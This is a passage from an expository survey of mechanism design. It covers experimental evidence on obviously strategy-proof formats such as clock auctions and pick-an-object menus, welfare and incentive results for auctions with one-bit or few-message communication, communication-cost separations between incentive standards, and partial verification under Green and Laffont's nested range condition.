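| Show a clock after sealed bidding | No | About half |
| Let subjects bid live on the clock | Yes | 12%, not statistically significant |
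| Show when other bidders quit | It already is | Almost 40% |

The step that makes honesty obviously dominant therefore contributes least. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) gives similar figures for people, whose bids deviate from honest bidding by an average of 9.3% in the sealed auction, 5.8% on a live clock with hidden exits and 3.5% on one with visible exits. The 5.8% figure is the least certain. When the reconstructed human data were repeatedly resampled, the clock with hidden exits produced smaller deviations than the sealed auction in 92.6% of the samples, and the clock with visible exits did so in all of them.

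In Zhang's account, the passive clock succeeds because it draws attention to the easy comparison between neighbouring bids. At each price, the bidder only has to decide whether she would want the prize at that price. In a plain sealed auction, she submits a single number and nothing prompts this comparison. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's statistical models of bidding are consistent with this account. In every format with a clock, including the passive one, the best-fitting model has bidders decide at each price whether to continue. A model in which bidders weigh all bids at once fits better only in the plain sealed auction.

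But subjects might instead learn from watching what happens to their own bids. The passive clock helps about one round later than the live clock does, and both explanations predict this delay, because subjects make their first sealed bid before they have seen the clock. The experiment separates the effect of obviousness from that of displaying a clock, but it does not show whether the passive clock helps through the display or through the feedback.

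The effect of visible exits is harder to explain, because a bidder who knows what the prize is worth to her has no use for the information. It helps significantly only when she sees it while bidding. Kagel and Levin found something similar in 2009 in auctions of several identical units. Subjects bid closer to their true values when they could see others drop out, even though honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy but only an ex post equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee.

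Some evidence does suggest that people recognise a dominant strategy more easily in a clock auction. Zhang cites two experiments that changed how much mistakes cost but not which strategy was dominant. Behaviour changed sharply in sealed second-price auctions but very little in ascending clock auctions, as if clock bidders were following a rule instead of weighing the payoffs. But these experiments also compare whole formats, so any of the three steps in the table could explain the difference. Experience in clock auctions also partly carries over to later sealed auctions. Harstad, who found this in 2000, attributed most of the effect to subjects learning that overbidding loses money.

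### Choosing one object at a time

For rules that lack an OSP protocol, such as deferred acceptance under most priorities, Bó and Hakimov offer an alternative in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*. Each person picks an object from a personal menu. The organiser may later reject the pick and offer her a smaller menu. She receives the last object she picked. Honesty means picking her favourite object from each menu. This strategy is not obviously dominant, because a rejection may leave her with something worse than she could have got by picking another object at the start.

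Bó and Hakimov compared this format with ranked lists and, where possible, with an OSP protocol. Zhang reports the following rates of truthful play:

| Rule | Ranked list | Pick an object | OSP protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, priorities that allow an OSP protocol | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, priorities that do not | 35% | 55% | None exists |

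For top trading cycles, both gains from picking objects are significant. For serial dictatorship, the gain of three percentage points is not significant, but subjects still received significantly better objects than they did with lists. A larger share of their remaining mistakes probably made no difference to the result. The OSP protocols raised truthful play further, but subjects received no better objects than when they picked from menus. An organiser who cares about the final assignment would therefore rank these formats differently from one who cares about truthful play.

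Honesty is not obviously dominant with either lists or menus, so the comparison between them shows that asking for one choice at a time can help for some reason other than obviousness. The evidence from top trading cycles is harder to interpret, because one person's picks can affect the menus that others see, and the step-by-step version may no longer have a dominant strategy.

The same reservation applies to *iterative deferred acceptance*, in which students apply to one school at a time and learn the result before applying again. In an earlier experiment, Bó and Hakimov found that this produced more honest applications and more stable matchings than ranked lists. Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz also found that students chose more truthfully when deferred acceptance was run step by step. Honesty is not a dominant strategy in Bó and Hakimov's iterative versions, so obviousness cannot be the cause.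 They attribute most of the improvement to feedback within the round, which lets a student discover that a deviation has failed while she can still choose differently.

### When gradual play does not help

Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, varied the rule and the format separately. Their subjects each owned one of five objects arranged on a line and had single-peaked preferences over them. The rule was either top trading cycles or Crawler, in which people move along the line by swapping with their neighbours. Subjects either submitted a ranking or chose stage by stage. Only the stage-by-stage version of Crawler is obviously strategy-proof.

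The experiment had 200 subjects, 50 for each of the four combinations, who played 20 rounds in groups of five. They could earn between 250 and 2,250 yen, depending on the object they received in one randomly chosen round. Chernulich and colleagues picked the preferences so that honest play led to the same assignment in all four combinations. They scored each assignment by how highly the subjects ranked the objects they received, and expressed this as a percentage of the score under honest play.

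| Version | Score | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler, gradual | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |
| Crawler, sealed | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Top trading cycles, gradual | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Top trading cycles, sealed | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |

Gradual play improved the score for Crawler but lowered it for top trading cycles, so running a mechanism in stages does not help by itself. Feedback cannot explain the difference, because subjects in both gradual versions were equally well informed about whether they had missed out on an object they had chosen. The remaining explanation is the structure of the choices. In gradual Crawler, a subject first decides whether to stay or which way to move, and then decides only whether to stop or continue.

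This is stronger evidence for an effect of obviousness than the clock experiments provide, although Chernulich and colleagues do not claim to have isolated that effect. Gradual Crawler also offers fewer options at each stage. Its higher rate of honest first choices partly reflects how honesty was measured, since choosing the right direction is easier than naming the best of five objects. Each version was also run in only two sessions. If outcomes within a session are treated as related, the difference in score between gradual Crawler and sealed top trading cycles is no longer statistically significant.

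Brown and colleagues tested an OSP protocol that did not improve outcomes. Two people divide 20 units of a good by the uniform rule, and each loses a dollar for every unit she gets above or below her peak. In the OSP protocol, they start with 10 units each and say whether they want more, less or the same. If one wants more and the other less, a unit passes between them at each step until one of them stops the process or has nothing left. Brown and colleagues compared this with sealed reports, public reports made in turn, and a version with live feedback. In the feedback version, subjects can keep changing their reports for a fixed time while they see the other person's current report and the division the two reports would produce, and only the final reports count.

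| Format | Subjects | Pairs that reached the uniform rule's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reports | 52 | 48.7% |
| Reports in turn | 38 | 53.9% |
| OSP protocol | 46 | 43.8% |
| Sealed reports with live feedback | 24 | 73.6% |

After adjusting for differences between the peaks, they estimate that feedback raised the rate by 24.9 percentage points (standard error 5.0). Sequential reporting raised it by 5.2 points (2.8), and the OSP protocol lowered it by 4.9 points (4.8), which is not significantly different from zero.

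At each decision, subjects in the OSP protocol acted honestly more often than in any other format, but they had more decisions to make. Suppose the peaks are 3 and 13, so that the rule assigns 7 and 13 units. To reach that division, the two people must make seven correct decisions between them. If each decision is right 95% of the time, all seven are right only 70% of the time. With sealed reports, if the second person honestly reports 13, the first can report anything from 0 to 7 and the division is still 7 and 13. Many pairs in the sealed version did reach the intended outcome through false reports.

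Reporting in turn had modest success even though the first person has no dominant strategy. Those who reported first behaved much like subjects in the sealed version, and those who reported second made good use of knowing the first report.

The experiment does not show how the formats perform when preferences are private, because subjects knew each other's peaks. Only two sessions used live feedback. The sessions with the OSP protocol took place in 2021 and all the others in 2017, so the two groups of subjects may have differed in ways unrelated to the format.

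### Explaining a sealed mechanism

Many large matching schemes collect ranked lists, and applicants make mistakes even when the stakes are high. The programme that assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs tells them to rank jobs in their true order of preference, which is the best strategy for all practical purposes. Even so, 17% of applicants in a survey cited by Li said they had submitted an untruthful list. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, recent applicants submitted untruthful lists 23% of the time.

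Survey answers may be unreliable, but some mistakes are visible in the rankings that applicants submit. In Israel and Hungary, some applicants to degree programmes ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. This field evidence all concerns sealed lists, so it shows that the problem is real but not whether another format would solve it.

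An organiser who must collect ranked lists can still change how the mechanism is explained. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested this with 542 people (255 online participants and 287 Cornell students). Everyone played the same ten rounds of deferred acceptance against three computerised participants, with four prizes at stake. Only the description and training beforehand differed. Two of the five descriptions presented the mechanism through the participant's menu, one with the steps for working out that menu and one without. Afterwards, 18 questions tested whether people understood that a false ranking could not help them.

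| Description | Understanding score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Usual steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with the steps for working it out | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the steps | 71% | 59% |

The standard errors are one or two percentage points for understanding and three for honest rankings. Knowing how the procedure works did little to help people see why honesty is best. Of those taught the usual steps, 76% could work out a match without a mistake on their first attempt, but they understood strategy-proofness barely better than people told almost nothing. People given the short menu description understood it best. Adding the steps for working out the menu removed most of the benefit.

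The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Gonczarowski and colleagues found no large differences between the descriptions in how often people ranked honestly. But people who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on the test mostly submitted honest rankings 80 to 100% of the time, compared with about half the time for everyone else. The experiment randomised the descriptions, not people's understanding, and those who score well may also be more careful in other ways. The finding therefore does not prove that teaching the others to the same level would make them equally honest.

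How much a menu description helps also depends on the rule. In an earlier experiment that Zhang reviews, menu descriptions did not change behaviour in a sealed second-price auction with five bidders, but they increased honest voting under a median rule.

### Choosing a format

An ascending clock with visible exits has the best record for selling a single item. Honesty is obviously dominant whether or not bidders can see one another exit. If bids must be sealed, Zhang recommends showing a rising price after the bids are in, which an online auction can do without changing anyone's incentives. This mainly helps repeat bidders, since they see the clock only after their first bid. Practice rounds could give newcomers the same experience.

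When people choose objects by priority, letting them take turns is better than collecting ranked lists. For rules with no OSP protocol, asking for one choice at a time has often improved behaviour, but the organiser should first check whether honesty is still a dominant strategy or only an equilibrium. The results for gradual top trading cycles are a reason to test the exact procedure before adopting it.

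An organiser should also count how many correct decisions an OSP protocol needs and consider what a single mistake would do. A protocol in which each person chooses once can tolerate far more carelessness than one in which anybody can end the process early for everyone. If a sealed list is the only practical option, it is better to give participants a short description of the menu than the details of the algorithm, although many of them will probably still misreport.

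## When each agent has only a few possible messages

The proof of the revelation principle relies on each participant having a message for every type she might have, as a sealed bid or a ranked list provides. Some protocols allow too few messages for this. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) mentions auctions for routing a single packet of data over the Internet, where a bid might have to fit into one or two spare bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question. Bidders may also be unwilling to disclose their exact values.

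When an agent has fewer messages than types, some of her types must send the same message. A function that violates the honesty inequalities still cannot be implemented. Even if a function satisfies them, the organiser can no longer run the direct mechanism and must decide what to ask and in which order.

### One yes-or-no answer each

Suppose Ann's and Ben's values for the painting are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The organiser wants to maximise *expected welfare*, the average value of the painting to whoever gets it. Expected welfare is 1/2 if the organiser tosses a coin and 2/3, the average of the higher of the two values, with full reports.

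Now suppose each bidder can answer only one yes-or-no question. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that the organiser can do no better than to ask whether a value is above some threshold. The simplest plan is to ask both bidders at once about the same threshold t. A yes beats a no, and a coin toss settles ties. Both say no with probability t², and the winner's value then averages t/2. Otherwise the winner's value lies above t and averages (1 + t)/2. Expected welfare is

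t² × t/2 + (1 − t²) × (1 + t)/2 = (1 + t − t²)/2,

which is largest at t = 1/2, where it equals 5/8.

The organiser can do better by treating the bidders differently. Suppose Ann's threshold is a, Ben's is b, and Ben wins ties. Ann's answer matters only if Ben says no, and his value then averages b/2. She should get the painting if her value is higher than that, so a = b/2. Ben's answer matters only if Ann says yes, and her value then averages (1 + a)/2, so b = (1 + a)/2. Solving the two equations gives a = 1/3 and b = 2/3.

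| Ann: at least 1/3? | Ben: at least 2/3? | Probability | Winner | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2/9 | Ben | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/9 | Ben | 5/6 |
| Yes | No | 4/9 | Ann | 2/3 |
| Yes | Yes | 2/9 | Ben | 5/6 |

Expected welfare is now 35/54, or about 0.648. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that no auction in which each bidder simultaneously gives one yes-or-no answer achieves higher expected welfare, under any equilibrium concept.

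A sequential protocol does. The organiser asks Ann whether her value is at least 1/2. If she says yes, it averages 3/4, so the organiser asks Ben whether his is at least 3/4. If she says no, it averages 1/4, and the organiser asks Ben about 1/4 instead. Ben gets the painting if he says yes, and Ann gets it if he says no. After a yes from Ann, expected welfare is 1/4 × 7/8 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 25/32. After a no, it is 3/4 × 5/8 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 17/32. The average is 21/32, or about 0.656. (Blumrosen and colleagues, whose example this is, print 0.653.)

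The order of moves therefore matters even under Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Xiong's equivalence between sequential and simultaneous mechanisms does not apply, because it relies on a simultaneous mechanism that can collect full types. The proof of the revelation principle fails at the step where the organiser carries out Ben's plan for him. Ben has three plans, depending on his value. Above 3/4 he always says yes, below 1/4 he always says no, and in between he says yes only if Ann has said no. The organiser cannot learn from a single yes-or-no answer which of the three plans to carry out.

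In each protocol, the thresholds cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal pieces. If the two values lie in different pieces, the painting always goes to the bidder with the higher value. If they lie in the same piece, the organiser cannot tell which is higher. The winner's value is then on average at the middle of the piece, while the higher value is on average two-thirds of the way up, so the average loss is one-sixth of the piece's length. With m pieces, each has length 1/m and the values share a piece with probability 1/m, so the expected loss is 1/m × 1/(6m) = 1/(6m²).

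| Protocol | Pieces | Expected loss | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both about 1/2, at once | 2 | 1/24 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Ann about 1/3 and Ben about 2/3, at once | 3 | 1/54 | 35/54 ≈ 0.648 |
| Ann about 1/2, then Ben about 1/4 or 3/4 | 4 | 1/96 | 21/32 ≈ 0.656 |
| Full reports | Unlimited | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |

### Making the answers honest

These figures assume that the bidders tell the truth. For the simultaneous rule with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, suitable prices make honesty a dominant strategy. Ann can win only by saying yes, and she pays 1/3 if she wins, so she should say yes exactly when the painting is worth more than that to her. If she says no, Ben gets the painting free whatever he says. If she says yes, he can get it for 2/3 by also saying yes, so he should do so exactly when it is worth more than that to him.

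As in the second-price auction, each winner pays the lowest value that would still have won, given the other bidder's answer. Blumrosen and colleagues show that such prices work if a higher message never reduces a bidder's chance of winning, and that simultaneous messages always contain enough information to calculate them. So when everyone answers at once, the organiser can limit messages without having to accept a weaker standard of equilibrium.

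In the sequential protocol, Ben's incentives are just as easy to arrange. He faces a take-it-or-leave-it price of 3/4 after a yes from Ann and 1/4 after a no. Suppose Ann pays 1/3 if she says yes and wins, and nothing if she says no and wins. After a yes, Ben refuses with probability 3/4, and after a no, with probability 1/4. If her value is v, her expected gains are

- 3/4 × (v − 1/3) = 3v/4 − 1/4 if she says yes, and
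- v/4 if she says no.

Saying yes is better exactly when v is above 1/2, so honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The important difference is the extra 1/4 that Ann pays on average if she says yes rather than no. It equals Ben's average loss from her yes. He loses the painting because of it if his value lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which has probability 1/2, and his value then averages 1/2. *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) uses this idea to set prices in general. Under its rule, if Ann wins, she pays Ben's average value in the cases where he refuses, which is 3/8 after a yes and 1/8 after a no. Her expected payments then differ by 3/4 × 3/8 − 1/4 × 1/8, which is again 1/4.

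Honesty is not an ex post equilibrium at these prices. If Ben's value is 0.1, Ann wins whatever she says, and an honest yes costs her 1/3 for nothing. The organiser can remove such regrets only with payments of a particular form:

1. If Ben's value is below 1/4, he refuses either way and Ann wins. She must therefore pay the same price p after a yes as after a no.
2. If his value is above 3/4, he accepts either way and Ann loses. Her payment q as a loser must also be the same after both answers.
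3. If his value is in between, a yes wins and a no loses. Ann compares v − p with −q, and she should switch from no to yes at v = 1/2, so p − q = 1/2.
4. Suppose participation is voluntary, so that no honest bidder may end up worse off than by staying away. If the painting is worth nothing to Ann, she says no and sometimes wins it anyway. The price p therefore cannot be more than 0, and q cannot be more than −1/2.

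The organiser would have to pay Ann at least 1/2 whenever she loses. She loses half the time, so the average cost is at least 1/4, while Ben pays an average of only 3/16. With the Bayesian prices of 1/3 and 0, the organiser instead takes in 5/16. Even paying losers would not make honesty a dominant strategy for Ann, because Ben hears her answer and could react perversely.

Ben's answer doesn't give the organiser enough information to set Ann's payment. Suppose she says yes and he refuses a price of 3/4. If his value is below 1/4, she would have won even if she had said no, so she should pay nothing. If it is between 1/4 and 3/4, she won only because she said yes, so she should pay 1/2. Giving Ben a third message, which takes one extra bit, solves the problem. He reports whether his value is low, middling or high while Ann answers her question, so the organiser can tell whether to charge her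 0 or 1/2. Expected welfare is still 21/32, honesty is dominant for both bidders, and nobody needs to pay a loser.

### More messages and longer sequences of questions

Blumrosen and colleagues also solve the case of two bidders with k messages each. If the organiser has no use for the painting, the best simultaneous rule gives it to the bidder with the higher message and always breaks ties in favour of the same bidder. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann's thresholds are 1/(2k − 1), 3/(2k − 1) and so on, and Ben's are 2/(2k − 1), 4/(2k − 1) and so on. Together these thresholds divide the range into 2k − 1 pieces, so the loss is 1/(6(2k − 1)²). A rule that treats the bidders alike produces only k pieces and loses 1/(6k²), nearly four times as much when k is large. With four messages each, the losses are 1/294 and 1/96. So the sequential protocol, with one answer each, does as well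 as a symmetric auction in which each bidder sends two bits.

If each bidder can send one of k messages, the organiser can keep the loss to the order of 1/k² for any distribution of values and any fixed number of bidders, while giving every bidder a dominant strategy and never charging anyone more than her value. The loss is this small because the chance that the leading bidders send the same message is of order 1/k, and so is the amount that can be lost when they do.

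To achieve this, the organiser has to know how the values are distributed. Without that knowledge, the organiser can space the thresholds equally and lose at most 1/k under any distribution, but no choice of thresholds can guarantee a loss of smaller order. The ordinary second-price auction doesn't require the organiser to know the distribution, so limiting the messages makes the organiser depend on beliefs about the bidders again, although the bidders still need none about one another.

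A similar rule maximizes revenue. If the seller can get only one answer from each bidder, the seller should offer the painting to Ben at 5/8 and, if he refuses, to Ann at 1/2. This brings in 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 25/64 on average, or about 0.391, compared with 0.417 for the best auction with full reports. With n bidders and one answer each, separate thresholds keep the welfare loss below 9/n when values are spread evenly. With a common threshold, the loss is of order (log n)/n.

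In many computer science problems, taking turns reduces the number of bits exponentially, but the saving is much smaller in a single-item auction. Blumrosen and colleagues prove that if n bidders send m bits in total in a sequential protocol, a simultaneous protocol with dominant strategies can do at least as well with roughly nm bits. A sequential protocol with m yes-or-no answers has at most 2^m − 1 possible questions, each of which sets one threshold. Each bidder can report where her value lies among all these thresholds in about m bits, so n bidders need about nm bits in total.

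Kos (2011), in *Asking Questions*, finds the best sequence of questions for two bidders. With K questions in total, the organiser does best to put all but one to the same bidder and then make the other bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With three questions and evenly spread values, the organiser asks Ann whether her value is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on her first answer. This shows which quarter her value lies in. The organiser then asks Ben whether his value is above the middle of that quarter. The thresholds now cut the range into eight pieces, and the loss falls to 1/384.

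This plan works because a threshold of Ann's is useful only if it falls between two of Ben's or beyond the last of them. Kos shows that seven messages for one bidder and three for the other do no better than four and three. The organiser therefore wants the two bidders to have nearly equal numbers of thresholds. The last question has 2^(K−1) versions, one for each history of answers, and all the earlier questions together have 2^(K−1) − 1. Giving Ben the last question and Ann all the others splits the thresholds as evenly as possible.

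If the organiser may ask each bidder only two questions, the best order is Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann. This order produces 14 pieces and a loss of 1/1,176, compared with 16 pieces and a loss of 1/1,536 when three of the four questions can go to Ann.

Kos also calculates exactly how many bits the best two-bidder protocol saves. A simultaneous mechanism needs 2K − 1 bits to match K sequential answers, so three bits replaced two in the example. Kos compares this with the revelation principle, under which people could replace any conversation with a single simultaneous statement in a rich enough language, but would first have to learn that language.

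### What incentives add to the cost of communication

In the one-bit auction, the organiser fixes the number of messages and maximises welfare. Fadel and Segal instead fix the social choice function and count the bits that a protocol needs in the worst case, first with honest agents and then with agents who need an incentive to be honest. They call the difference the communication cost of selfishness.

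For ex post equilibrium, the extra bits are needed to work out payments. Suppose the painting is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to Ann and anything from 0 to 5 to Ben. If both are honest, three bits are enough to find who values it more. Ann reports her value in two bits, and Ben says in one whether his is higher. No payments make honesty an ex post equilibrium in this protocol. To prevent regret, Ann's payment may depend only on whether she wins and on Ben's value. But the organiser learns only whether Ben's value is higher than her report, so winning must cost her a fixed amount more than losing.

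- If that amount is at most 2.5, Ann gains by claiming 4 when her value is 3 and Ben's is 3.5.
- If it is more than 2.5, she gains by claiming 1 when her value is 2 and Ben's is 1.5.

Fadel and Segal show that no other three-bit protocol works. Five bits are enough. Ann again uses two, and Ben uses three to say which of her four possible reports his value exceeds.

The same construction limits how much communication is needed in general. If a protocol uses b bits, it has at most 2^b − 1 points at which someone answers. The organiser can ask the agents to state simultaneously what they would do at each of those points, which takes at most 2^b − 1 bits. Fadel and Segal prove that suitable payments then exist whenever the function passes the test for its direct mechanism. The number of bits needed is therefore finite, but it could be exponential in b.

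For functions that maximise total value, a method that needs far fewer bits often works. The organiser finds the outcome, asks each agent what that outcome is worth to them, and pays each agent the sum of the others' answers. Every agent then wants the total value to be as large as possible. This adds only the bits the agents need to state one value each. It doesn't save money, though, since in an auction the organiser would have to pay the loser the winner's full value.

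The extra communication needed for ex post incentives can be unlimited when measured by the average number of bits instead of the worst case. Suppose the organiser repeatedly asks Ann and Ben whether their values lie in the upper half of the remaining range, and stops when their answers differ. This takes about four bits on average, however finely the values vary. But ex post payments require the organiser to learn at least one value exactly with some fixed probability, so the average number of bits grows without limit as the values become more precise.

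Bayesian incentives affect communication differently. Fadel and Segal prove that if types are independent and suitable payments make a function strategy-proof, every protocol that computes the function can have Bayesian payments without extra bits. That is why prices of 1/3 and 0 were enough to make Ann honest. When a function can be implemented only with Bayesian incentives, however, the organiser may have to keep agents from learning too much before they answer, and this can take many extra bits.

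Fadel and Segal give an example with a manager and an expert. The manager wants one of k results. The expert knows which of k actions leads to each result, and has private preferences among the actions. If both are honest, the manager names the result and the expert names the action, which takes 20 bits when there are 1,024 actions. But an expert who knows the goal can name whichever action she likes best. If she has to describe the effects of all the actions before hearing the goal, each action is equally likely to be chosen whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. That takes nearly 8,800 bits. Fadel and Segal prove that any protocol with Bayesian incentives needs more than 400 bits for 1,024 actions, and that this lower bound grows in proportion to k, while honest agents need only about 2 log k bits.

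### Exponential gaps between the standards

Fadel and Segal did not know whether ex post incentives could require as much extra communication. In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2021), Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues proved that they can, even with two agents. Dobzinski and Ron independently found a similar construction at the same time.

In the example by Rubinstein and colleagues, Ben holds a private string of n binary digits and does not care about the outcome. There are n + 1 outcomes in a row, and Ann can accept only two neighbouring ones, i and i + 1. Ben's i-th digit determines which of her types get which outcome. If the digit is 0, the function gives different outcomes to two types that are nearly indifferent between them, so the prices must be almost equal. If the digit is 1, it gives different outcomes to two types that both prefer outcome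 i + 1 by about 2^i, so the prices must differ by about that much. The price differences add up to a binary number that contains Ben's entire string.

With n = 1,000, Ann can describe her type in 12 bits, and Ben can settle the outcome with one more. But the prices of the first and last outcomes together must reveal all 1,000 of Ben's digits, so a protocol that also computes the payments needs at least 500 bits. The example depends on stakes that range from 2^−1,000 to 2^1,000, which no real auction has. With two agents, the gap between computing the outcome alone and computing the payments too can be large only if the payments take many bits to write down. Dobzinski and Ron give a three-agent example that avoids such extreme payments.

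Rubinstein and colleagues also found an exponential gap between ex post equilibrium and dominant strategies. Suppose two rooms contain 20 paintings each, and Ann and Ben will each get ten from each room. In each room, Ann values one set of ten at 4, the remaining ten at 1, and any other set at 0. For every way of splitting a room into two sets of ten, Ben values one set at 5 and the other at 0. The organiser wants to maximise total value, which means splitting each room into the two sets Ann values and giving Ben the one he wants.

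A cheap protocol asks Ann to name her split in each room without saying which half she prefers, and then lets Ben choose. There are 92,378 possible splits per room, so Ann needs 17 bits for each and Ben needs one, or 36 bits altogether. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium. It is not dominant for Ann, because Ben could plan to react as follows:

- If she names her true splits, he leaves her the worse half in both rooms, worth 1 + 1 = 2.
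- If she names a false split in the second room, he leaves her the better half in the first, worth 4.

This problem would not arise with only one room, because a false split would always leave her with nothing. With two rooms, Ben can reward her for lying about one by giving her the contents of the other. Collecting sealed reports prevents this, but Ben must then state his preference for every split in both rooms, which takes 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed by any protocol with dominant strategies grows exponentially with the number of paintings.

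Such preferences are artificial, but Dobzinski and colleagues found the same gap in two standard kinds of auction. In one, two bidders divide m identical items, and each values an extra item less the more she already has. The number of bits required grows only as a power of log m for ex post equilibrium, but at least in proportion to m log m for dominant strategies. In the other, the items differ and bidders have *gross substitutes* valuations, meaning that a rise in the price of one item never makes a bidder stop wanting another. The number of bits then grows as a power of m for ex post equilibrium and exponentially in m for dominant strategies. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) traces the difficulty, in these auctions and in the two-room example, to strategies in which one bidder's reply depends on what another has said.

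An organiser who accepts slightly less than the maximum value can sometimes get by with less communication. For identical items, Dobzinski and colleagues give a protocol with dominant strategies that comes within any chosen percentage of the maximum and needs little communication. For bidders with arbitrary valuations of different items, they prove that no deterministic protocol with dominant strategies can guarantee much more than 1/m of the maximum unless it uses exponentially many bits. A randomised protocol can guarantee a fraction on the order of 1/√m.

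These results assume that everyone hears every message. If bidders could send messages to the organiser in private, less extra communication might be needed, but Dobzinski and colleagues know of only one auction where this helps. Dobzinski had shown earlier that with two bidders whose possible valuations are sufficiently varied, the organiser can move from ex post equilibrium to dominant strategies with only modestly more communication. The new paper shows that this fails with three bidders.

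Whether it is worth sending so many bits to get dominant strategies depends on how much the organiser fears replies like Ben's in the two-room example. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) calls this kind of behaviour "bizarre".

### When a full report costs too much

Even without a formal limit on messages, a full report may be too long to send. If an auction offers 30 different items, a bidder's type includes a value for each of more than a billion bundles, as Fadel and Segal point out. In the direct mechanism, she must report all of these values, even for bundles she has no chance of winning. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm raised this objection in 2004.

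Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show that the revelation principle can fail if the agents' welfare depends on how much they communicate. In their example, Ann and Ben each hold a number with 1,000 binary digits. The two numbers are either identical or agree in at most nine places. Ann and Ben each earn 1 for correctly saying whether the numbers are identical, but only if they have sent no more than ten bits. If both send their first ten digits to a mediator, who tells them whether the digits match, they always answer correctly, because different numbers cannot agree in ten places. This is an equilibrium. Sending the whole number is never an equilibrium, whatever the mediator does with it, because an agent who sends 1,000 bits earns nothing.

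Working out a type can take as much effort as sending it. Halpern and Pass describe a player who can earn 2 dollars by correctly saying whether a very large number is prime, loses 1,000 dollars if she is wrong, and gets 1 dollar for declining to answer. Game theorists usually assume she will do the calculation, but the effort could easily outweigh the extra dollar. A bidder who has to research the value of each bundle faces a similar tradeoff. She may answer honestly if the protocol asks only about the bundles she might win, even if she would not do so when asked for her full type.

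## When agents cannot take every action, or actions have costs

In some settings, agents have enough messages to name their types, but an agent's type determines which messages she can send. As Strausz (2017) points out in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, anyone can claim to have 20 dollars in her pocket, but someone with only 10 cannot put 20 on the table. A bidder limited to one or two bits, by contrast, has too few messages to name her type but can send the same ones whatever her type is. Limits that depend on type help the organiser by ruling out some lies, but they can also make it necessary to let agents misreport.

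### Messages that only some types can send

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave the standard example. Ann is the only agent, and her type is 1, 2 or 3. There are two outcomes, x and y, and she prefers y whatever her type. She can exaggerate a little but not a lot:

| Ann's type | Messages she can send | Outcome the organiser wants |
|---|---|---|
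| 1 | 1 or 2 | x |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | y |
| 3 | 3 | y |

In the direct mechanism, message 2 leads to y. If Ann's type is 1, she sends 2 to get y, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

The organiser can still implement the function by answering messages 1 and 2 with x and message 3 with y. Type 1 cannot send 3, so she gets x. Type 3 sends 3 and gets y. Type 2 also gets y, but only by falsely claiming to be type 3.

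The last step of the revelation principle's proof fails here because it assumes that Ann could carry out every other type's plan in the original mechanism. Type 2's plan is to send message 3, which type 1 cannot send. When type 1 reports 2 in the direct mechanism, the organiser in effect sends message 3 for her.

### The nested range condition

Green and Laffont also worked out when this cannot happen. Their *nested range condition* requires that if type a can report b, and type b can report c, then type a can report c. The example violates it, because type 1 can report 2 and type 2 can report 3, but type 1 cannot report 3.

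Suppose the condition holds and some mechanism implements f, with type b sending message c. In the direct mechanism, a report of b leads to the same outcome as c did in the original mechanism. If type a can report b, she could also have sent c in the original mechanism, where she did at least as well with the message she chose, so she has no reason to report b. If the condition fails, the principle fails for some preferences and some function, as in the example.

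Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, mentions an online marketplace where users can pretend to arrive later than they did, but not earlier. This case satisfies the condition because a user who can pretend to have arrived at noon can also pretend to have arrived at any later time that a noon arrival could claim. The condition tends to fail when people can get away with small lies but not large ones. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the condition may be too restrictive.

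Finding a good mechanism is much harder when the revelation principle fails. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best one is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is true even when there are two outcomes and all types have the same preferences, as in Green and Laffont's example.

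Sometimes the organiser also has to forbid a message. In another of Strausz's examples, the three types can send the same messages as before and the organiser again wants x for type 1 and y for types 2 and 3, but now type 1 prefers y and the other two prefer x. If message 2 leads to x, type 2 will send it and get x instead of y. If it leads to y, type 1 will send it and get y instead of x. If the organiser forbids message 2, each type has only one message left, and the organiser can answer 1 with x and 3 with y.

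When every type can send every message, an organiser can treat an unwanted message like one that agents are supposed to send. But when some types cannot send certain messages, this might give a type an outcome she could not otherwise reach. The organiser can instead respond to unwanted messages with a penalty that every type dislikes, such as a large fine.

### Asking for everything an agent can show

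Green and Laffont let Ann send only one message. If she can send two, the organiser can tell all three types apart. Only type 2 can send both 2 and 3, because type 1 cannot send 3 and type 3 cannot send 2. The organiser chooses y if Ann sends 3, with or without 2, and x otherwise, so type 2 no longer has to pretend to be type 3.

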